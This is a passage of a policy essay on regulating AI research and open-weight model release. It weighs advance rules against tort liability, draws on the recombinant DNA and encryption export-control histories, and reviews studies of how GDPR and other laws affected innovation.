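# Regulating AI research and open release: effects on innovation and on liability for released models

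## From research to release: where rules and liability can apply

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following instructions that a programmer wrote. The most capable models are general-purpose, so one model can write an essay, find a fault in computer code and answer a medical question. Governments that want to limit the harm from such models can set rules for research and training, put conditions on release, or wait until something goes wrong and let the courts decide who pays. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, calls the choice of timing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

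### One model, from idea to use

A model that helps an attacker shut down a hospital's computers might begin as a research idea, such as a new way of rewarding a program for writing code that works. A few researchers and their funder decide whether to pursue the idea, with no such attack in mind. A law could apply to the grant, the experiment or the publication of the result. At this stage there is no product, and the same idea might lead to a tutoring program or to nothing.

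The next party is the developer, the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. Its staff collect text, images and code from across the internet and filter out some of the harmful material. Copyright and privacy law already apply to this step, and a legislature could add a duty to leave out dangerous material. The main training run, or pre-training, follows. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators can easily find a project of that size, which is one reason several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, as their threshold. However, compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

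The training run produces the model's weights. A modern model is a network of simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers, billions of them in a large model, whenever the model makes a mistake. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explain in *Untangling AI Openness* that even complete access to the source code is not enough for an outsider to know how a model will behave, because what it has learned is in the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

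The developer then refines the model, usually training it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and tests what it can do. At this stage, a law can require tests, a published safety plan, an outside audit, or a licence to continue. The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface, and decides on release.

The next stage is adaptation by downstream developers, meaning anyone who changes another organisation's model or builds it into a product. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples and can add or remove behaviours. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that put the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1 per cent of the original training cost. Most of the cheap improvements studied in that research raised test scores by more than a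 fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes by accident when a downstream developer uses harmless data. A law could require downstream developers to test what they have changed, but there are thousands of these developers, from hobbyists to multinationals, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when the paper was written.

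The last group is users, including attackers, whose conduct is already a crime. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing project Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that the law should place each duty on whoever controls the relevant choice. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, distribution sites for the integrity of files, companies that build products for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. A company that trains, hosts and sells a model controls most of these choices, but publishing the weights spreads them among different parties.

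### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale, and the table simplifies both.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Change or delete the model at will |
| Hosted app or website | Send requests and read the answers | Log use, filter it, ban users, withdraw the model |
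| Hosted programming interface | Build the model into other software; in some cases fine-tune it | The same |
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Publish a newer version, which people may ignore |
| Open weights with data and code | All of that, and study how the developer made the model | The same |

Staged access moves a model along this range. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first gives trusted partners or the public hosted access, looks for dangerous features, trains the model further if necessary, and publishes the weights only when it is confident that little systemic risk remains. The developer can thus gather information about the model before publishing the weights, which is the only step it cannot reverse.

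"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, although companies and politicians often use them interchangeably. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. An open-source model also has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and some definitions also require the release of training code and information about the data. Meta's Llama 3.1 was open-weight but not open-source by this standard, because its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

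### Why open weights are a separate legal problem

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed whatever it later learned. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined attacker will have kept a copy or will find one elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The usual remedy for a dangerous product, an order to take it off the market, therefore does very little once the weights are public.

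The developer also has none of a host's controls over downloaded copies of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls: monitoring use, limiting its rate, spotting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The attacker on the hospital can strip out the safeguards and connect the model to hacking tools without the developer knowing. A law that requires every developer to monitor its users, or to be able to switch its model off everywhere, is therefore in practice a ban on open weights.

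These facts are largely undisputed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept both in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They add two qualifications that matter for any rule. The largest models take so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, and even the host of a closed model has limited knowledge of what its customers ultimately do with it. Loss of control also has benefits. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own premises without sending patient records to anyone. A further question is a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

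### The rules, applied to one attack

Suppose the attacker used the model to write a program that locked the hospital's computers. A patient was harmed because an operation was delayed, and the hospital spent millions on repairs.

Advance regulation imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. The law might require a developer to test whether its model can break into computer systems, publish a safety plan, or obtain a licence. A developer that skipped the test would face a penalty even if no hospital was ever harmed. If the model passed every test and a hospital was harmed anyway, the developer would have met its duty, and the regulation alone would not entitle the hospital to compensation.

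Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Under negligence, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which a company releases a system without properly evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. The victim's case is plausible if the criminal could not have built the worm without the system, or if reasonable safeguards would have stopped him. Courts give heavy weight to any breach of a safety statute or of normal industry practice. The developer's best defence is that a stranger's crime was unforeseeable, but that defence gets weaker each time a developer publicly warns about such crimes. A more practical obstacle is that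 the hospital may never find out which model the attacker used, or that he used one at all.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The dog's owner pays, however good the fence was. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but the developer could not use its careful testing as a defence. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect them to be slow to add to it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues for extending strict liability to AI, because present law gives victims nothing unless they can prove negligence.

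Product liability, the law on defective products, is only partly strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains the American version. If a product left the factory different from its own design, the maker is liable without proof of fault. In our hospital's case, the developer might have uploaded the wrong file, a version without the safety training. If the hospital's complaint is about the design itself, it must show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a model trained without hacking material. If the complaint is about warnings, it must show that the developer's were inadequate. Both of these tests are close to negligence. The hospital would first have to persuade the court that a model is a "product", which is unsettled, as is much else about how American courts treat released software. A legislature can also soften any of these rules with a safe harbour, which protects a developer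 that meets stated conditions.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, based the choice between advance regulation and liability on four considerations: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether anyone would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. The first tends to favour liability for AI, because developers know their models better than any agency does. The second and third favour regulation. After an attack, a developer can expect to pay the chance that victims sue and win, multiplied by the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose the harm is $2 billion, the developer has $500 million in assets, and the chance is one in five. The expected payment is then $100 million, a twentieth of the damage. A developer that considered only its own costs would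 reject a $150 million precaution that was certain to prevent the attack. A hobbyist has almost nothing to pay with, so a lawsuit could ruin him and still leave victims with most of their losses. In a formal companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell concluded that neither tool is always better and that using both together is generally best.

The question of knowledge is more complicated for AI than Shavell's first consideration suggests. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the best liability rule, but warns that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models, since future plaintiffs could use the findings as evidence. Because society depends on developers for much of what it knows about those dangers, Ramakrishnan also wants advance regulation,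 with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that the investigation takes place.

### The two arguments

Opponents of rules on research argue that small developers would struggle to comply. A doctoral student with a new training method or a four-person team with a half-built model has no product, no customers to share the cost and no revenue to pay a lawyer. A duty to foresee misuse would force them to guess, because they cannot describe the risks of uses that nobody has thought of. Buytaert once favoured something like drug approval for software but gave up the idea, because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has no such list. Large companies can handle the paperwork, but Williams and colleagues note that regulation can weigh disproportionately on smaller actors, and Nobel and colleagues fear that broad liability would crush volunteer projects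 and leave the field to the incumbents. Society would not see what it had lost, because the experiments would never have been run. The rules may also fail to improve safety if the same research goes ahead in another country. Opponents would therefore leave research alone and act against the people who put a model to a harmful use.

The case for liability and controls on release starts from the fact that the company releasing a powerful model gets the benefits while others bear much of the harm. The company gains users, reputation and free improvements to its technology from outside programmers. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, and the attacker is probably abroad, anonymous or unable to pay compensation. A company in this position will test too little and release too much, even if everyone who works there is conscientious,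 because its competitors face the same incentives. It was also the only party that could have prevented all the later misuse at once, by holding the weights back for another three months of testing. Yet Nobel and colleagues argue that American law may reward the wrong choice. A developer that has given up control can plead that it had no means of preventing the harm, so the least reversible form of release may carry the least legal risk.

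These arguments largely concern different people. The first is most convincing for a student, and the second for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and knows what its tests found. They conflict over people who give away a powerful model and earn nothing from it, and over whether a rule can tell these groups apart. Training cost is a workable dividing line, except when someone changes the behaviour of an expensive model for less than a hundredth of what it cost to train.

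### How to measure an effect on innovation

Claims about whether a rule slowed innovation rest on a few measures, the oldest of which is patents. Patents are public, dated and easy to count, but many software firms rely on secrecy or speed instead, and a researcher who releases a model openly may never file one. Firms also file patents to block rivals, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more invention.

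Economists also count the firms or products that enter a market. This measure is more relevant to the complaint about small developers, but it gives a serious laboratory and a thin copy of someone else's app the same weight. Investment figures are available quickly and in dollars, but they measure inputs rather than results. They also change with interest rates and fashion, and a few enormous AI deals can outweigh all the others. If money moves from Paris to London, the French figures show a loss even though the world has as much research as before.

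Withheld releases, meaning models that a company delays or keeps out of a country because of that country's rules, are limited evidence of how regulation affects innovation, even though they look like the most direct evidence. The company chooses what reason to give, and it may be bargaining with the regulator at the time. Sometimes the rule was meant to cause the delay. Counts of withheld models also leave out models that nobody started developing.

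All four measures need a comparison group, because AI has grown so fast that almost any figure will have risen after almost any law. The better studies compare affected firms or countries with ones the rule did not cover, to see whether the affected group fell behind. Even a good comparison measures only a rule's drawbacks, not the harm it prevented, such as an attack on a hospital.

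## Two earlier controls on research: recombinant DNA and encryption

Before AI, the United States restricted research in two fields that had no mature industry yet. Its rules covered experiments in genetic engineering in the 1970s and publication on encryption in the 1990s. Neither case has a proper comparison group, so most of the evidence on whether the rules delayed research comes from people who took part.

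### Recombinant DNA: rules on experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 biologists could put a foreign gene into a bacterium, which then copied the gene every time it divided. The bacterium they usually used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and some of their planned experiments used genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody knew whether an altered strain that escaped from a laboratory could make people ill.

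In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments until someone had assessed the danger. The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

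The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued those rules as guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment and sorted the rest by presumed danger, requiring stricter containment at each higher level. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria weakened so that they would die outside the laboratory.

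The NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA research were a condition of funding, so they bound universities much more tightly than companies. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, writes in the foreword to Donald Fredrickson's memoir that this was enough at first because most of the funding was federal and scientists who broke the rules could lose it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique without authorisation on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, imposed penalties that affected Cline's existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years. Companies spending their own money could not be penalised this way, although Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals to the committee.

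Local governments could go further. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The council eventually passed an ordinance that made the NIH rules compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

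The NIH loosened the guidelines slowly at first, as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 text may have been its lack of a clear procedure for revision, more than its strictness, because this made a proposal to amend the rules look like a proposal to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was worried that the committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Some of the other organisers later proposed abolishing the committee. The NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained.

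### What the delay cost

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the committee set the research back by two or three years at most, and he considers at least part of that delay prudent given what anyone knew in 1975. He gives no calculation, and he was judging a system he had helped to run. Fredrickson had even more reason to defend the system. Yet he concedes in his preface that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so made it harder to find out how large the risks were, an effect that counts of patents or firms would not measure.

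The rules also burdened some researchers more than others. In 1978 a Harvard team that hoped to clone the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to work at the highest level of containment. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech built its insulin genes from synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover, and announced its success the same year.

The industry grew. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech opened in 1976, the year of the guidelines. Walters cites trade association figures that put drug companies' research spending at $1.5 billion in 1980 and $22.4 billion in 2000. This growth does not show that the rules did no harm, because spending could have risen fifteenfold even if the industry had started two years late and patients had waited two years longer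 for a drug.

Most of that growth also came after the NIH had relaxed the rules, and it had other causes. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and the Bayh-Dole Act made it easier for universities to own and license inventions from federally funded research. Drug companies' spending also covers much more than gene splicing. Comparing countries is little help because, according to Walters, other industrial nations seem to have relaxed their rules at about the same time.

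It is also unclear what would have happened without the guidelines. Some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency, and Cambridge came close to a ban. The NIH rules may have sped up research compared with either of those outcomes. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses this history to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. But the scientists' rules were backed by a dominant funder that could punish anyone who ignored them. Private companies pay for the largest AI training runs, so the same condition on government grants would restrict doctoral students but not developers with hundreds of millions of dollars.

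### Encryption: a licence to publish

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Putting code on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. The export rule therefore also restricted what American researchers could publish.

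Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department his source code (the human-readable text of the program) and papers explaining it, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department refused to let him publish either the code or the academic paper (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes his complaint that he could not teach the method, present it at conferences or publish it in a journal or an online discussion group.

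In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein, holding that the encryption regulations were unconstitutional, but she suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication and let the government "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Fletcher also compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. The panel expressly did not decide the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

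But in September 1999 the court's judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The larger panel never ruled. Rozenshtein says the government settled, while Mark and Scher say it withdrew the case, but both sources agree that the opinion binds no court. The opinion has still been influential. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court said the same about a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what the program did. People who cite these cases for the slogan "code is speech" tend to omit that the court upheld the order.

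By then the government had dropped most of the controls. Rozenshtein quotes a passage in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, credits the case with changing the export rules.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the control of the Commerce Department, which still required export licences for strong products. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export retail products of any strength to most customers after a technical review. Anyone could also post freely available source code after telling the government where to find it. Bernstein was a student when he first asked permission and a professor by the time the appeals court ruled.

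### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of penalising it afterwards. The standard example is a rule requiring a licence to publish, because an official can suppress a book by not answering the author's application. A law requiring a licence to release model weights would be a prior restraint if the weights are speech, and otherwise would be closer to a law requiring a licence to sell explosives.

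Rozenshtein argues that weights are functional objects, used mainly to make a machine do something. Unlike source code, which programmers write partly for one another, weights are not written by anyone, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing by reading through billions of them. Researchers can learn about a model by studying its weights, but Rozenshtein, borrowing from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, replies that if being informative were enough, everything would be speech, since the best way to explain almost any object, such as a new padlock, is to hand it to someone. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* extends the argument to rules against releasing models with dangerous capabilities, comparing them to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which a state may impose even if it stops protesters from burning an effigy.

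Other writers disagree. The Cato Institute says that AI tools represent the views and choices of their developers. That is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose model, which will defend opinions its developers reject and answer questions they have never thought about. An essay in Lawfare argues more convincingly that language models are models of expressive activity, so rules on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply.

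Users may have the best claim. Rozenshtein acknowledges that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game's object code is not speech. He answers that most people use AI models through the cloud and don't need the weights. However, that answer depends on hosted models staying available. Transformer reports in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that an export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer in June 2026. Cloud access also doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers.

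Rozenshtein seems right about the weights, though whether they count as speech matters less than both sides suggest. Under *Corley*, a court can treat a program as speech and still uphold a restriction on what it does. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny in such cases, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. A rule against publishing models that help people make biological weapons would probably pass this test, but one against publishing models that criticise the government would not.

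### What a licensing system would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but concludes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because courts could otherwise strike down the whole system if they ruled that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. Fletcher's panel found that the encryption rules failed this test because an application could wait indefinitely and no court could review the final decision. The Center for American Progress has proposed similar safeguards for government restrictions on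 AI models, with mandatory disclosures, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

These protections suit films better than model weights. If a censor runs out of time, he must let the film be shown, but the state can still prosecute if the film turns out to be illegal. If a safety agency runs out of time, the developer can publish weights that nobody can recall. A longer deadline gives the agency time to test the model but makes the scheme more closely resemble the one Bernstein challenged. The review period could start while the developer still offers the model only through its own servers, so that testing does not hold up all use of it.

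Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases if its procedures are fair, even if models have some First Amendment protection. They think classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because courts would presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. American law would thus give a student's paper on a new training method more protection than a company's release of a finished model.

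Mark and Scher also argue that, constitutional limits aside, an agency would need new authority from Congress and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### How far the comparisons hold

The biologists of 1975 also feared something they could not recall, a bacterium that would multiply outside the laboratory. They decided to keep it inside while they learned more. An AI developer can do much the same by training and testing a model on its own servers, but the comparison no longer holds once it publishes the weights. The NIH could relax its rules gradually because it could tighten them again if a weakened strain proved dangerous, whereas a developer cannot withdraw a published model. The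 guidelines were also designed to prevent accidents by trained scientists, who had every reason to cooperate. Sealed rooms and weakened strains would have done much less to stop someone who wanted to cause an epidemic.

Encryption software is closer to open weights in one way, since anyone can copy it. But it mainly defends the people who use it. The government complained that it could no longer read some messages, a real loss to police and intelligence agencies because criminals use encryption too. Still, nobody could have used Snuffle to break into a hospital's computers. A powerful model can help the hospital find flaws in its systems and also help an attacker exploit them, so the success of free encryption is weak evidence that releasing such a model freely would be safe.

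The encryption case is better evidence about whether controls work. A doctoral student could write strong encryption, and so could programmers in other countries, so American firms bore the cost of the rules while foreign customers could turn to other suppliers. US export law now requires officials to consider foreign development of a technology, the effect of a control on American research and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, applies those considerations to AI software and finds that controls on it would have limited effect. The most capable models are harder to replace than Snuffle was, because few organisations can afford to train one. But a single one of those organisations, in a country with looser rules, could undercut a control by publishing a comparable model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce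 the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, still sees a use for export controls, provided that officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

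## Measured effects of privacy law, firm-size rules and injury suits on innovation

Economists can now track thousands of firms before and after a change in the law, and some of their studies have a comparison group, which the histories of recombinant DNA and encryption lack. This work covers privacy law, employment law and injury lawsuits, and almost none of it concerns rules on AI research. Its relevance to AI therefore depends as much on how these laws and lawsuits harmed innovation as on how large the harm was.

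### Privacy law and the app stores

The European Union (EU) passed its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. It covers any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever the firm is based, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The law raised costs for phone app developers and threatened their income from targeted advertising.

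*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, the store lost roughly 1.1 million more apps than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

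The departures mattered little to users, because the apps that left had only about 3 per cent of the market. The loss of new apps is more worrying, because higher costs seem to have deterred good ideas along with bad ones, a risk that also applies to research in general. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would deter only those likely to fail, and new apps' share of usage would hardly change. Instead it fell by 45.3 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps. Developers did have some foresight, since the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by less, 40 per cent. Janßen and colleagues also estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, but that figure assumes that success is unpredictable and that the slump in new apps is permanent.

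It is much less clear that the GDPR caused all of this. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps by EU developers left the store, as did 37.7 to 50 per cent of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign of how far the law reached, but one would also expect it if the cause had nothing to do with Europe.

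A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford proposes that Google's own removals caused the loss of apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop. As evidence for the GDPR's role, Janßen and colleagues report that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave, and that the apps that left had seldom been updated. But Google was also removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, so both patterns fit either explanation.

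The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was about as steep in Apple's store, which Google's purge could not have affected. But it began before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway. The paper's most believable evidence of harm is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed anyone who had left the business, but it suggests that the law did real damage, though probably not enough to halve the supply of new apps by itself.

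### Venture investment

Studies of investment have better comparisons. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) applied a triple-difference design to deals from 2014 to 2019. They measured how financing changed in industries that depend heavily on personal data, subtracted the change in industries that do not, and compared the result for Europe with the same calculation for the United States. This removes the effects of anything that influenced all European start-ups, such as a weak economy, or data businesses everywhere, such as a change in investors' preferences.

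Financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent, in relative terms, in the exposed European industries. American investors also led fewer deals there. This matters because Europe has little venture capital of its own. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture investment at 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States. An earlier paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that the losses were largest for newer firms and came mostly after the law took effect in 2018, rather than when the EU passed it in 2016.

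The 19.2 per cent figure applies to one kind of deal, not to European venture capital as a whole. It may also overstate the worldwide loss, because a deal that moves from Berlin to Boston counts twice in the gap between Europe and America, as a European fall and an American rise.

### AI patents and a banned chatbot

Opponents of AI regulation often cite a more direct figure. In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, Leroe-Munoz of the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, writes that countries under the GDPR had 10.8 per cent fewer AI patents than other countries, after adjusting for the gap between the two groups before the law. He says the law took effect in 2018 and the results cover 27 countries over seven years.

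In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) counted AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They date the GDPR from 2011, when they say the EU announced it. The law passed in 2016 and applied from 2018, so it applied for less than two of the nine years in their "after" period.

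The choice of date matters because AI changed so much in those years. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues report in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity* that China's share of the world's AI patents rose from negligible in the early 2000s to a majority by 2021–2022. China and the United States are both in the comparison group, so Europe could have fallen behind them for reasons unrelated to privacy law. Yoon and colleagues report that the result holds when they leave out the countries with the most patents or date the law from 2016 or 2018. They report that it also holds when they allow for fixed differences between countries, which their main model does not include.

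Yoon and colleagues also mistakenly read their logarithmic estimates as percentages, which is roughly right only when the estimates are small. An estimate of −0.108 means a fall of 10.2 per cent rather than 10.8 per cent, a minor difference. But they report that countries with a low score for "indulgence", one of their measures of national culture, produced about 103 per cent fewer patents, which is impossible. The correct figure is about 64 per cent.

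The direction of the finding may well be right. *Data-Biased Innovation* compares patent applicants by how much they depended on EU markets, and finds that the more exposed ones moved towards AI methods that need less data. AI patenting in the EU also appears to have fallen overall, while established firms became more dominant. This study's design is more convincing, and it shows a change in the kind of research as well as the amount. The 10.8 per cent figure shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of a rule on AI. Even policies meant to promote AI can reduce patenting for a while. Liu and colleagues found that inventors in countries that adopted such policies at first produced fewer patents than inventors elsewhere, but more novel ones.

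At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. In a later paper covering over 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both papers measure the effect of losing a finished tool for a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about rules on the research that produces such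 tools.

### The 2 per cent figure

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examined why the United States spends a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the EU. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attribute 1.7 per cent of the gap to the strictness of regulation, with a margin of error from −4.0 to 9.7 per cent. They attribute far more to fragmented capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public spending on research.

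Their measure of strictness is the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which scores barriers to competition, such as limits on who may enter a trade. It was not designed to measure the burden of privacy or AI law. The shares they attribute to the six causes add up to more than 150 per cent because the causes overlap, so they cannot be read as separate parts of the gap. And if the GDPR drove away American investors, as Jin and colleagues found, that damage would be counted under "venture-capital depth" instead of regulation, because controlling for something a rule may have changed tends to hide the rule's effect.

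Tomić and Dragičević also compared patents in privacy technology before and after the GDPR. European patents grew by 22.6 per cent and American ones by 47.4 per cent. Among "high quality" patents, European ones grew faster, by 70.9 per cent against 44.2 per cent. But they count a patent as high quality if its applicants came from more than one country or its inventors from at least three, so a team from France, Belgium and Germany qualifies while one from California, Texas and New York does not. When they compared the EU with a weighted mixture of similar countries, they estimated that the GDPR had a negative effect, but this result could easily have been due to chance. Regulation is therefore unlikely to explain most of Europe's lag, though the evidence does not show that it has no effect.

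### Firms that stop at 49 employees

French employment law offers a cleaner experiment because its costs begin at a specific firm size. According to Vereckey's *Does regulation hurt innovation?*, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, offer union representation, share profits with staff and spend a minimum amount on training. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) matched the tax records of 182,348 French firms from 1994 to 2007 with their patents.

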